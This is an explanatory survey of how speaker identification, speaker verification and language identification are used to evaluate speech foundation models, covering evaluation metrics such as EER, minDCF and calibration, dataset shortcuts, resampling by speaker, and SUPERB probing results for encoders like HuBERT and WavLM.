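# Speaker Identification, Speaker Verification and Language Identification as Tests of Speech Foundation Models

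## The tasks, the models and the question

Speaker recognition means automatically recognizing a person by their voice, and language recognition means automatically recognizing which language a person is speaking. Engineers have worked on both for decades, and researchers now also use them to test speech foundation models, which are large models pretrained on a great deal of speech and reused by others for many tasks. De Seyssel and Dhekane (2025), in *Which Evaluation for Which Model?*, put both kinds of test in a category they call "indexical", which covers stable markers of who a speaker is and what group the speaker belongs to, such as voice, accent, dialect and language. They put passing states, such as emotion and style, in a separate category.

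A person's voice is more stable than the language they speak, since a bilingual can switch languages between two sentences. A language label therefore describes the recording, while a speaker label describes the person. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these tests comes from data in which speaker and language are correlated.

### What one recording carries

A ten-second voice message contains words in some language, spoken by a person with a particular vocal tract, accent and mood. It also contains the echo of the room, background noise, and the changes that the microphone and phone line make to the sound. All of this arrives as one stream of numbers, with nothing to mark which parts came from the speaker and which from the room or the equipment.

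*SpeakerLLM* (2026), which trains an audio language model to explain its verdicts about pairs of voices, illustrates how many factors are mixed together in a recording. Its model answers first describe the noise and reverberation in each recording, then compare gender, age range, linguistic background, pitch and timbral brightness (roughly, how sharp or dull a voice sounds), and only then turn to the remaining cues to identity. Two strangers of the same sex and age from the same town would match on most of that profile, while someone calling with a cold on a bad line might not match a message they left last week.

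The same property can also play different roles in different tasks. Bai and Zhang (2020), in *Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, list accent among the traits that make a voice personal, along with vocal tract shape, larynx size and rhythm. Accent is also what the model must identify in accent recognition, but it is mostly a nuisance in language identification.

### Four tasks

Speaker identification means choosing which of a fixed list of known speakers produced a recording. A voice assistant shared by a household of four does this when one of them asks it to read out "my" calendar. In Bai and Zhang's formulation, the system holds an enrolment recording for each of K speakers, scores the similarity of each to the new recording, and returns the speaker with the highest score.

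Speaker verification means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. A bank does this when it compares a caller's voice with a sample on file. The system computes one similarity score and accepts the match if the score passes a threshold. Researchers call each pair of recordings a trial. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (2026) formally defines a trial as a pair of single-speaker recordings plus a key that equals 1 if the two speakers are the same and 0 if they are not. A trial with key 1 is a target trial, and one with key 0 is a non-target trial. Non-target trials differ a good deal in difficulty, since two sisters are harder to tell apart than a man and a woman.

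Language identification (LID) means deciding which language a person speaks in a recording. An emergency line needs it to find the right interpreter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run the best-known public evaluations of LID, poses the task as a series of yes-or-no questions. In its 2022 round, each system had to score every speech segment for each of fourteen target languages (Lee, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023, *The 2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation*).

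Language verification means deciding whether two recordings are in the same language, which may be one that was absent from the system's training data. An archivist with a single labelled tape in a rare language could use it to find others in that language among unlabelled tapes. *LLM-Based Language Verification and Multimodal Ensemble for Spoken Language Recognition* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) uses the term in this sense, but the usage is not settled. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test of synthetic speech, uses it to mean checking whether a language identifier labels the output as Pashto, which is ordinary LID with an expected answer.

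### Known and unknown speakers

Speaker identification is closed-set if the speaker of every test recording must be on the list of known speakers, and open-set if the speaker may be someone else. A closed-set household device that can only choose among its four residents will identify a visitor as one of them.

Bai and Zhang point out that verification is formally open-set identification with one enrolled speaker, and similar techniques serve for both. However, the two tasks have different requirements. To name one of four residents, a system only needs to rank them, and it can use any cue that separates those four people. Pitch and speed might be enough, or the fact that one of them always talks from the kitchen. To verify a stranger, the system needs a measure of similarity that works for people in general and an absolute threshold for "close enough", since there is nobody else on the list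 to compare with. Bai and Zhang add that some published work trains and tests on the same speakers, whereas most real systems must be able to enrol new ones.

The usual method for handling speakers a network has never heard is the one in *X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018), which trained a network to identify the speakers in its training data, removed the output layer, and kept the vector from an earlier layer. That vector, called a speaker embedding, is a list of numbers representing one recording, and it should lie close to the vectors of other recordings by the same person. The hope is that a network that has learned to tell thousands of people apart has learned differences that also distinguish people outside its training data. *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (2026) uses the same method but starts with a pretrained speech model.

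Language recognition can also be tested on languages the network was not trained on. In *Spoken Language Recognition using X-vectors* (2018), Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues trained one network on the fourteen languages and dialects of NIST's 2017 evaluation and another on 57 languages from an older collection. They then fitted a small classifier for the fourteen on top of each. The network trained on the matching languages had an error cost of 0.140, and the other had 0.168 (lower is better). They note that some of the gap may come from differences in recording conditions, so it does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar languages. The rules of the 2026 TidyLang Challenge, given in *Challenge Task*, separate familiar from unfamiliar languages. Systems must name the language for 35 languages they have trained on, and judge 40 others from 20 to 65 seconds of enrolment speech.

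### Four kinds of model

A speech encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for every few hundredths of a second. Self-supervised encoders learn to do this from audio alone, without transcripts or speaker names. The best-known ones are wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both from Meta, and Microsoft's WavLM. All three learn by filling in hidden stretches of a recording from the context. wav2vec 2.0 has to pick the correct option for a hidden stretch from a set whose wrong options come from elsewhere in the same recording. Since every option has the same voice, knowing the voice gives little help in choosing. HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds a hidden stretch belongs to, and those clusters follow speech sounds more than speakers. So neither objective directly rewards speaker information much, but neither penalises it, and it may help with the predictions because the same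 vowel has different resonances in different vocal tracts. WavLM's training comes closer to rewarding it explicitly. Its developers mixed noise or a second voice into part of the training audio and still had the network predict the sounds of the original speaker, which it can hardly do without telling the two voices apart.

Supervised multilingual models learn from labelled speech. OpenAI's Whisper was trained to transcribe many languages, translate them into English and output a tag for the language. This training explicitly rewards language information but not speaker information, since two people who read out the same sentence have the same correct transcript. Meta's MMS is a hybrid that adds labelled training to a wav2vec 2.0 encoder, and one version of it identifies 4,017 languages. *PashtoTTS-Bench* uses both models to identify languages but treats neither's output as definitive, because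 Whisper can label speech as another language even when native speakers have confirmed it is Pashto.

Audio language models accept a recording and answer in text or speech. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, which combines a pretrained speech encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts the encoder's vectors into the language model's input format. Training focuses mainly on what people say and mean, with some classification of accent, gender and emotion. The encoder may therefore not preserve speaker identity (Audio Flamingo 3, for instance, uses a Whisper encoder), the connector may not pass it on, and the language model may never have been trained to use it.

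Specialist speaker-embedding networks are the yardstick for everyone else. The x-vector network of Snyder and colleagues is the simplest to follow. It cuts the recording into frames of 25 milliseconds, and its first five layers look at short windows of up to fifteen frames. A pooling layer then takes the mean and the standard deviation of the results over the whole recording. Two more layers follow, and an output layer with one unit for each training speaker. The embedding is the 512 numbers from the first layer after the pooling. Averaging over the recording washes out much of the wording and keeps whatever stays constant throughout, which is what one wants for a voice. Unfortunately a room and a microphone stay constant too. To counter this, the training set contained extra copies of the recordings with added noise, music, background chatter or echo, under the same speaker's name. With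 these copies in the training of both the network and the classifier that compares the vectors, the equal error rate on a set of English-language videos fell from 9.40% to 6.00%. (This is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent; guessing gives 50%.)

ECAPA-TDNN and NVIDIA's TitaNet are later networks of the same family that give more weight to the informative parts of the signal. The ECAPA-TDNN that Thebaud and colleagues used as their reference had an equal error rate of 0.89% on the original trial list of VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube. Of the four kinds of model, only these specialists are trained with a loss that rises every time the network confuses two people. The network can also lower that loss by using anything else associated with a person in the training data, such as a usual studio or a native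 language, so these models need some care even as a reference.

### From telephone calls to general benchmarks

Bai and Zhang date research on speaker recognition to the 1960s at the latest, but NIST provided a common measure when it began its speaker and language evaluations in 1996. The first speaker evaluation had 10 systems and 4,000 trials. Recent ones typically have hundreds of systems and millions of trials, according to Greenberg (2024), in *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*. Leading systems of the 2000s tried to split each recording into a part due to the speaker and a part due to the channel, meaning the phone, the line and the session. Dehak, Kenny and colleagues (2011), in *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification*, reported that the supposed channel part also carried information about the speaker. They instead put all the variation into one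 compact vector, the i-vector, and removed the channel effects as far as they could in later steps. In the same year, Dehak, Torres-Carrasquillo and colleagues (2011), in *Language Recognition via Ivectors and Dimensionality Reduction*, applied the method to language recognition. X-vectors followed in 2018 for both tasks. With celebrity interviews added to the training data, they had an equal error rate of 4.16% on the English videos, against 7.45% for a standard i-vector system. Later, general benchmarks such as SUPERB attached small task-specific networks to a frozen encoder (one whose pretrained weights stay unchanged) and scored speaker identification alongside phoneme recognition and emotion recognition. These benchmarks use the speaker score to help describe a general model, which is a larger claim than the early evaluations had to support.

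### From a high score to a stable marker

Suppose a model does very well on a speaker test. The tempting conclusion is that it captures a stable marker of identity, something that belongs to this person and will still be there tomorrow on another phone. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The label is right: recordings with the same label really share the property under test.
2. No shortcut predicts the label, where a shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer in the test data without being that property.
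3. The result carries over to new people and new conditions.

Speaker and language labels are not fully reliable. *TidyVoice* (2026) draws on Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings, which identifies speakers only by client ID, and more than one person may record under the same ID. A cleaning procedure for this data uses an existing speaker verification model to compare one file under each ID with all the others under that ID. This should catch real mix-ups, but it may also discard recordings of the same person that the model fails to match, which would make the test easier where current systems are weak. The problem with language labels is more a matter of definition. NIST's fourteen target languages of 2022 include South African English and Indian-accented South African English as separate entries, so part of the "language" score measures accent recognition.

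The easiest shortcut to see is the speaker's sex. If half of the non-target trials pair a man with a woman, a system that detects only sex will get all of those right and never reject a true match. This is why the plan for the 2024 speaker evaluation from NIST (2024) rules out cross-gender trials, and why *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* matches its non-target pairs by gender. Other shortcuts are harder to notice. In the 2022 language evaluation, all the Oromo and Tigrinya speech came from a broadcast collection based in Ethiopia, while the three Arabic varieties came from telephone calls in a collection based in Tunisia. Oromo and Tigrinya were the easier languages to detect, and Lee and colleagues found that telephone speech was harder than broadcast speech across the systems. The two languages may be easier because they are distinctive, as neither has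 a close relative among the other twelve. But a system that detected only Ethiopian broadcasts would have scored well too, and nobody can tell the two explanations apart because the test included no Oromo telephone calls.

Whether a test shows how well a system carries over to other conditions depends partly on which trials the organisers build. NIST's 2024 plan includes trials across different phone numbers, across Tunisian Arabic, French and English, and between telephone calls and video sound. It also averages the audio score over eight groups of trials, divided by gender, by whether the languages match and by whether the sources match, so that a large number of easy trials cannot outweigh failures on hard groups. The language experiments of Snyder and colleagues, whose training data contained little speech from videos, show how much the choice of trials can matter. When their network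 named the language directly, its error cost was 0.155 on telephone and broadcast speech and 0.256 on video. When a separately trained classifier used embeddings from the same network, the figures were 0.130 and 0.149. The two versions would have looked fairly similar if tested only on telephone and broadcast speech.

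## How the tests are scored

Speaker verification requires a similarity score and a chosen threshold for any model. Specialist networks usually use the cosine of the angle between the two recordings' embeddings as the score, while an audio language model's score can be calculated from the probabilities it gives to the answers "Yes" and "No".

### False acceptance, false rejection and the equal error rate

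False rejection, also known as a miss, means turning away a target trial, such as a bank's own customer. False acceptance, or a false alarm, means letting a non-target trial through. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) gives the usual formulas for the two rates at a threshold θ:

P_miss(θ) = target trials scoring θ or less ÷ all target trials

P_fa(θ) = non-target trials scoring more than θ ÷ all non-target trials

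The miss rate is the fraction of target trials rejected, and the false acceptance rate is the fraction of non-target trials accepted, so neither depends on the ratio of target to non-target trials in the test. Raising the threshold increases misses and reduces false acceptances.

Suppose a test has five target trials, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five non-target trials, with scores of 0.65, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 rejects one target (0.3) and accepts one non-target (0.65). The false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate are both 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%.

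In a real test the two rates move in small steps and may never quite meet, so strictly speaking, as *t-DCF* (2018) points out, a finite set of scores has no EER. To work around this, the code for *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), which tests verification under combinations of noise, emotion and other conditions, finds the threshold where the two rates are closest and averages them. *InterBias-SV* also points out that an EER can be worse than the 50% expected from guessing. *TS-SP* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured an EER of 62.26% for the audio language model Kimi-Audio on VoxCeleb1's original trial list, which means that the model tended to give higher scores to pairs of recordings from different speakers than to pairs from the same speaker. Reversing the order of the scores would have lowered the EER to about 38%.

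The EER is popular because it is a single number and doesn't require anyone to decide which error is worse. But users typically need either few false acceptances or few false rejections, which is why NIST advises against the EER, according to *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets* (2022).

### What the errors cost

When genuine attempts are rare, a system with a 20% error rate accepts far more impostors than genuine speakers. If only 1 attempt in 100 is genuine, 10,000 attempts include 100 from the right person and 9,900 from impostors. At the threshold of 0.5, the system accepts 80 of the genuine attempts and 1,980 of the impostors, so fewer than 4% of the attempts it accepts are genuine. It makes 2,000 errors in all, while a system that rejected everybody would make 100.

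The detection cost function (DCF) takes this into account. It weights each error rate by the cost of the error and by how often the occasion for it arises:

DCF(θ) = C_miss × P_tar × P_miss(θ) + C_fa × (1 − P_tar) × P_fa(θ)

Here C_miss and C_fa are the costs of a miss and a false acceptance, and P_tar is the expected share of target trials in use. The evaluators choose all three before seeing any scores, and P_tar need not match the share of targets in the test data. To make the result readable, NIST divides it by the best cost available without listening to the audio, which comes from either always accepting or always rejecting. With equal costs and 1% targets, always rejecting is the cheaper of the two, and the normalised cost simplifies to

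P_miss(θ) + 99 × P_fa(θ)

The minimum of this over all thresholds is the minDCF. For the ten trials above it works out as follows.

| Threshold | Targets rejected | Non-targets accepted | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 39.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0 |
| 0.68 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 |

The minDCF is 0.4, at a much stricter threshold than the EER threshold. With these settings, the normalised cost at the EER threshold is always 100 times the EER, so at that threshold any system with an EER above 1% would do worse than one that rejected everyone.

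The official baseline of the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge, a contest in verifying speakers across languages, shows how much the two measures can differ. *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the development data the baseline has an EER of 3.07%, which looks good, but a minDCF of 0.82, which means that even the best threshold gives a detection cost only 18% lower than rejecting everyone. The two measures can also rank tests differently. On one of the challenge's evaluation lists the baseline has an EER of 9.06% and a minDCF of 0.65, and on the other 11.59% and 0.60. A minDCF at 1% targets depends mostly on the few non-target trials with the highest scores, which barely affect the EER. A few mislabelled pairs, such as recordings one volunteer made under two IDs, could therefore make the minDCF much worse and leave the EER almost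 unchanged.

The choice of metric can also change how systems rank. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) compared 18 public systems on 26 sets of trials. ReDimNet2 came second by average EER (10.53%, against 10.58% for SAM-ResNet100), but SAM-ResNet100 came second by minDCF (0.390, against 0.419 for ReDimNet2). *OpenSVBench* calculates minDCF assuming that 5% of trials are targets, while the TidyVoice organisers assume 1%, so their minDCF figures are not directly comparable. A system that misses 30% of targets and accepts 0.5% of non-targets has a normalised cost of about 0.80 with 1% targets and 0.40 with 5%.

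The strict setting also needs a lot of data. The 0.4 in the table was calculated with no false acceptances among five non-target trials, and one at that threshold would have added 19.8. With 100,000 non-target trials, each false acceptance adds about 0.001, which is one reason evaluations use such long trial lists.

### Why accuracy misleads

Plain accuracy is the share of trials that the system gets right, so the more common type of trial counts for more. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues trained the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity speech, and tested it on a random tenth of the trials of CN-Celeb, a Chinese counterpart. This subset has 1,776 target trials and 346,654 non-target trials. Since 99.49% of the trials are non-targets, a program that always answered No would be 99.49% accurate.

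Training lowered the model's accuracy from 89.72% to 34.89%, and both versions were far less accurate than the program that always answers No. But the EER nearly halved, from 31.93% to 16.74%, because the trained model was much better at scoring targets above non-targets. Its accuracy fell because it accepted far too many non-targets (65.44%), along with 99.61% of the targets.

Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend always reporting the performance of the best system that ignores the input. One way to include this baseline in the score is to divide a model's error rate by the baseline's. On the CN-Celeb subset, the baseline always answers No and has an error rate of 0.51%, which becomes a normalised score of 1. The untrained model scores about 20 and the trained one about 128, which shows that the untrained model's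 accuracy of 89.72% is not a good result. The normalised score still gives every error the same weight, and because the subset has so few targets, it mostly measures how often a model answers Yes.

### Ranking well and deciding well

The EER and the minDCF both measure how well the scores rank the trials. Each uses the threshold that works best on the test data, which nobody can find in practice without knowing the answers. Suppose a bad phone line lowered all ten scores in the example by 0.25. The order would stay the same, and so would the EER and the minDCF. But a bank that had set its threshold at 0.5 would now turn away three of its five genuine customers.

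Something similar happened to the trained model on CN-Celeb. The shortage of targets only partly explains the low accuracy. With targets and non-targets weighted equally, the error rate at the model's own threshold (Yes if "Yes" is the more likely answer) is still 33%, about twice the EER. On VoxCeleb1's original list, which is closer to the training data, the equivalent error rate is 4.3%, almost exactly the EER of 4.37%. The threshold was therefore about right for VoxCeleb but wrong for CN-Celeb. Even the wording of the question can shift the threshold. When Li and colleagues asked in Chinese instead of English, the EER on the VoxCeleb1 list barely changed (4.50%), but false acceptances rose from 6.18% to 20.12%.

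A table of EERs for different conditions does not show these shifts, because each condition gets its own threshold. Kamel and colleagues therefore caution that their figures for separate groups and conditions do not describe the risk in a working product that uses one shared threshold.

The standard remedy is to have the system output a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) in place of an arbitrary score:

LLR = log [P(evidence | same speaker) ÷ P(evidence | different speakers)]

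A likelihood ratio of 99 means that the evidence is 99 times as probable if one person made both recordings. This is not yet the probability of a match, which also depends on how common matches are. If 1 attempt in 100 is genuine, the odds before listening are 1 to 99, and a ratio of 99 brings them to even. The best rule is therefore to accept whenever the ratio is at least

C_fa × (1 − P_tar) ÷ (C_miss × P_tar)

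If a false acceptance and a miss are equally bad and 1% of trials are targets, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 99. A bank that considers a false acceptance ten times as bad as a miss would use 990. It can calculate this threshold without collecting new test data to tune it.

All of this works only if the ratios are calibrated, meaning that they can be taken at face value. Formally, a ratio of r should occur r times as often among target trials as among non-target trials. NIST's 2024 speaker evaluation tests this by fixing the thresholds in advance. It requires LLRs, applies thresholds of log 99 and log 199 (for 1% and 0.5% targets), and averages the two normalised costs. It also reports the minimum cost, and a large gap between the actual and minimum costs suggests badly placed thresholds. According to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013), the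 cost in earlier NIST speaker evaluations covered only one such setting, so a system could be calibrated at that setting but not at others.

Calibration also gives the EER a more useful meaning. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021) shows that if a system is perfectly calibrated and weighs misses and false alarms equally, its error rate is at most the smallest of P_tar (the share of target trials), 1 − P_tar and the EER. Always rejecting gives an error rate of P_tar, and always accepting gives 1 − P_tar. The EER is the highest error rate that such a system can have at any share of targets. As P_tar rises, the best threshold falls, and the error rate changes with a slope of P_miss − P_fa. The error rate therefore peaks where P_miss and P_fa are equal, and its value there is the EER.

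Without good calibration, the guarantee does not hold. Brümmer and colleagues tested an x-vector system on three datasets, one of which contained very clean speech. On that dataset the EER was only about 0.1%, but the actual error rate was far higher than both the EER and the error rate the system would have had if it ignored the audio. The calibration did not hold on the cleaner recordings. A more complex scoring stage, trained on more diverse data, was much better calibrated on all three datasets. Both the scoring stage and its training data changed, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

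Some evaluations measure calibration over all thresholds with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, C_llr. If r is the likelihood ratio the system outputs for a trial, C_llr is the mean of two averages, that of log₂(1 + 1/r) over the target trials and that of log₂(1 + r) over the non-target trials. A system that always outputs a ratio of 1, which provides no evidence either way, gets a C_llr of 1, and confident mistakes push it far higher. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* splits C_llr into two parts. The first is the cost that remains after the best rescaling of the scores that preserves their order, and it measures ranking. The second is the loss due to poor calibration.

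### Scoring language identification

A language identifier that picks one language per recording can be scored by accuracy, averaged in one of two ways. Suppose a test has 900 English recordings and 100 Welsh ones, and the system gets 98% of the English recordings and half of the Welsh ones right. Micro accuracy counts every recording equally and comes to 93.2%. Macro accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each language and comes to 74%.

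The gap can be just as wide within one language. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, tested an ECAPA-TDNN language identifier on Common Voice recordings of English spoken with foreign accents. The mean accuracy was 34.5%, while the macro average over accents was 57.0%, presumably because the accents with the most recordings were among the hardest. The first figure weights each accent by its share of the recordings, and the second weights all accents equally. Accuracy on a given helpline's calls would match neither figure, because it depends on that helpline's mix of callers.

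With NIST's yes-or-no questions about each language, misses and false acceptances return. The 2022 plan from NIST (2022) combines them in an average cost over N languages:

C_avg(β) = average of P_miss over the N languages + β × average of P_fa over all N × (N − 1) ordered pairs of different languages

The weight β is 1 if half of the trials are expected to be in the target language and 9 if a tenth are. The final score is the mean of the costs at these two weights, computed with fixed thresholds of log 1 and log 9 on the LLRs, so it penalises poor calibration as well as poor ranking. A system that missed 10% of the trials in each target language and accepted 2% of the trials in each wrong one would have costs of 0.12 and 0.28, for a score of 0.20.

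Because every pair counts equally, this average can hide a complete failure on a few languages. For example, a system could identify twelve of the fourteen languages in the 2022 evaluation perfectly but accept every Zulu or Xhosa recording as both languages. Only 2 of the 182 ordered pairs would go wrong, and the score would be about 0.055. If the same system had to choose one language and picked between Zulu and Xhosa at random, its macro accuracy would be 93%, even though it would be right on only half the recordings in those two languages.

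Two additional figures reveal this. Accuracy on the worst language would be 50%, and the standard deviation across languages would be 17.5 percentage points. *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (2024), a benchmark for multilingual speech models, reports both kinds of figure to encourage research that serves every language. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) instead averages results for the worst fifteen languages. Both papers compute these figures from transcription errors and score language identification by average accuracy alone. When each language has only a few minutes of test speech, the result for the worst one is noisy, because chance alone will put some language at the bottom. Averaging the worst fifteen reduces that noise.

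Calibration also matters, for example when a system should pass uncertain calls to a human, and macro-F1 does not measure it. *Anuvani-LID* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026) compared 25 ways of training an identifier for Indian languages, with macro-F1 as the main measure. A language's F1 combines the share of its recordings that the system finds and the share of the system's guesses for that language that are right. Macro-F1 is the average over languages. Several versions trained with a loss based on angles between vectors had a macro-F1 of 0.825 to 0.837, close to the best result of 0.840. But the calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, was 0.75 to 0.79 for models trained with losses of this kind and 0.023 for the best version.

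Ferrer and colleagues object to both measures. Macro-F1 treats a single choice among many languages as a set of separate detection tasks, and the result depends on how one averages them. A system that ignored the audio and always reported how common each language is would be perfectly calibrated, so a low calibration error does not show that a system is good. Ferrer and colleagues prefer to score decisions by expected cost and probabilities by a measure such as cross-entropy, which rewards both accuracy and appropriate uncertainty. NIST's 2022 plan lists cross-entropy as a secondary measure.

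### Counting speakers as well as recordings

A test with 1,000 recordings from 20 people contains less information than a test with 1,000 independent recordings, because a speaker's accent and microphone tend to be the same in all their recordings. Suppose a language identifier gets 80% of the recordings right. If they were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. At the other extreme, the identifier gets everything right for sixteen speakers and everything wrong for four, so the test has in effect only 20 observations and the margin is about 17.5 points. Real tests fall between these two extremes.

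Ferrer and colleagues warn that confidence intervals are too narrow if they ignore that some recordings share a speaker. They recommend a bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the existing one and recomputes the score on each. When recordings share speakers, they advise drawing whole speakers rather than individual recordings. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026), a study of what speech encoders represent about rhythm and intonation, draws whole speakers with replacement 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

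Dependence is harder to handle in speaker verification, because each trial compares two recordings and the same person may appear in thousands of trials. Martin, Greenberg and Kacker (2017), in *The Impact of Data Dependency on Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, found that it increases the standard error of the results. A bootstrap with two layers of resampling gave more cautious estimates than one with a single layer. A list of 300,000 trials can therefore leave much uncertainty if it reuses a small group of people.

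The uncertainty can be large, as it was for the foreign-accented English in Bafna and Wiesner's study. The system's accuracy was 34.5%, and resampling by speaker gave a 95% interval of 23.7% to 48.4%. On FLEURS, a much larger collection of read speech in 102 languages, the same system's accuracy was 89.3%, with an interval of 89.0% to 89.6%.

Two systems can differ clearly even when the intervals around their scores are wide, because both are tested on the same speakers and may make more errors on the same ones. Ferrer and colleagues recommend computing the difference between the two scores on each resampled test set and checking whether the interval for that difference excludes zero. If the claim is about a training method rather than a single trained model, they also recommend retraining with different random seeds, because a lucky seed can make a method look better than it is.

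## Testing speaker information in frozen speech encoders

Researchers usually test what a speech encoder has learned about speakers by freezing it and training a small network, called a probe, to recognise voices from the encoder's output. A good score can come from how the encoder arranges its output, from what the probe learns during training, or from both, and the main difficulty with these tests is telling how much each contributes.

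*SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known benchmark for frozen speech encoders. It began with ten tasks, including transcription, emotion recognition, speaker identification and speaker verification, and it uses the same probe for every encoder on a given task. Its multilingual offshoot, ML-SUPERB, adds language identification. An earlier benchmark, NOSS (2020), covered non-semantic speech tasks and left out transcription.

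### The SUPERB protocol step by step

Both speaker tasks use celebrity interviews from VoxCeleb1. Identification covers 1,251 known speakers, with 138,361 recordings for training and 8,251 for testing. For verification, the probe trains on 148,642 recordings. The test pairs come from 4,874 other recordings, whose speakers may not appear in the training recordings.

The encoder first processes each recording with its weights frozen. HuBERT Base, for example, produces a vector of 768 numbers every 20 milliseconds at each of its 13 levels (an initial convolutional stage and twelve transformer layers). HuBERT Large has 25 levels and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

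The next step merges the levels into one. If h(l, t) is the vector from layer l at time t, the probe works with the weighted sum

h(t) = α₁ h(1, t) + α₂ h(2, t) + … + α_L h(L, t)

The weights α are never negative, add up to 1 and stay the same throughout a recording. The probe learns them separately for each task, so the speaker tasks can use different layers than transcription does.

For identification, the rest of the probe averages h(t) over the whole recording and passes the average through one linear layer, which computes a score for each of the 1,251 speakers. The probe predicts the speaker with the highest score. For HuBERT Base this layer has nearly a million weights, but because the probe has no hidden layer, it can only separate speakers whose averages already lie on different sides of flat boundaries.

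For verification, the probe is an x-vector network like Snyder and colleagues', with several nonlinear layers. Yang and colleagues trained it with a loss that requires the correct speaker's score to exceed the others by a margin, and they compared each pair of recordings by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They did not use speech from the larger VoxCeleb2 or add noisy copies of the training data. For each pairing of encoder and task, they tried learning rates from 0.1 to 0.0000001 and kept the best.

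### How the two speaker tasks disagree

The scores below come from the 2021 paper, except those for Data2vec Large and WavLM Large. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reported those when it extended the comparison to 33 models. TERA is an early self-supervised encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of the spectrum, and Data2vec is a later one from Meta.

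| Input to the probe | Identification accuracy | Verification EER |
|---|---|---|
| Filterbanks | about 0.1% | 9.56% |
| TERA | 57.57% | 15.89% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 75.18% | 6.02% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 86.14% | 5.65% |
| HuBERT Base | 81.42% | 5.11% |
| HuBERT Large | 90.33% | 5.98% |
| Data2vec Large | 76.77% | 5.73% |
| WavLM Large | 95.49% | 3.77% |

Filterbanks, the traditional input to speech systems, measure the energy in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The 2021 paper gives their identification accuracy as 8.5E-4. This must be a fraction, because 8.5E-4 percent of the 8,251 test recordings would be less than one recording. As a fraction, it corresponds to 7 correct answers, and random guessing would get 6 or 7. On verification, however, filterbanks had an EER of 9.56%, better than five of the fourteen encoders in that paper. TERA's identification accuracy was more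 than 57 points higher than that of filterbanks, but its verification EER was more than 6 points worse.

So filterbanks contain information about the speaker that the linear probe failed to extract. That failure may be specific to VoxCeleb1. *SUPERB @ SLT 2022* (Feng, Dong and colleagues, 2022) repeated the protocol on new recordings of 60 people reading sentences aloud, and the linear probe identified the right speaker from filterbanks 48.17% of the time. Having fewer speakers to choose from makes the task easier, but random guessing among 60 people would be right less than 2% of the time.

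On VoxCeleb1, HuBERT Large identified the speaker correctly in 90.33% of recordings and HuBERT Base in 81.42%, but Base had the lower EER on verification (5.11% against 5.98%). Part of Large's lead on identification may come from its longer vectors, which give the linear layer a third more input values. On the new recordings of Feng and colleagues, Large was better at both identification (80.00% against 70.33%) and verification (an EER of 9.81% against 13.92%), so Base's advantage on verification does not hold on every dataset. That test also used far less training speech, at most five hours against 340 hours for VoxCeleb1.

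WavLM Large scored clearly best on both tasks in 2024, but the verification scores below it are mostly too close to rank. Yang and colleagues ran significance tests on the Large versions of WavLM, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Data2vec and found that every pair differed on identification. On verification, Data2vec did not differ significantly from wav2vec 2.0 (p = 0.60) or from HuBERT (p = 0.12), even though it trailed HuBERT by more than 13 points on identification. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differed with p = 0.04, which is weak evidence across six comparisons. The tests did not include the Base encoders, but the verification gap between HuBERT Base and Large is probably not due to chance, since at 0.87 points it is more than twice the gap between HuBERT Large and wav2vec 2.0 Large.

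The identification ranking of these four encoders also held when the probe had only 30 or even 5 training recordings per speaker, and when the recordings contained added noise or echo.

### Present in the output or easy to read out

An encoder computes its output from the recording, so by the data-processing inequality, the output cannot contain more information about who is speaking than the recording did. At best, the encoder preserves that information in a form that a probe can learn to use from limited training data. The probe's score measures accessibility, which Yang and colleagues define as how easily a shallow classifier can extract the information. A low score does not show whether the encoder discarded the information or kept it in a form that is hard for the probe to extract.

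A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which layers it uses. Before SUPERB, researchers usually used only an encoder's last layer. On speaker identification, wav2vec 2.0 Base reached 45.62% accuracy with the last layer and 75.18% with a weighted sum of all layers. HuBERT Base rose from 64.84% to 81.42%. The encoders were identical in both tests, so a researcher who tested only the last layer would have badly underestimated the speaker information in them.

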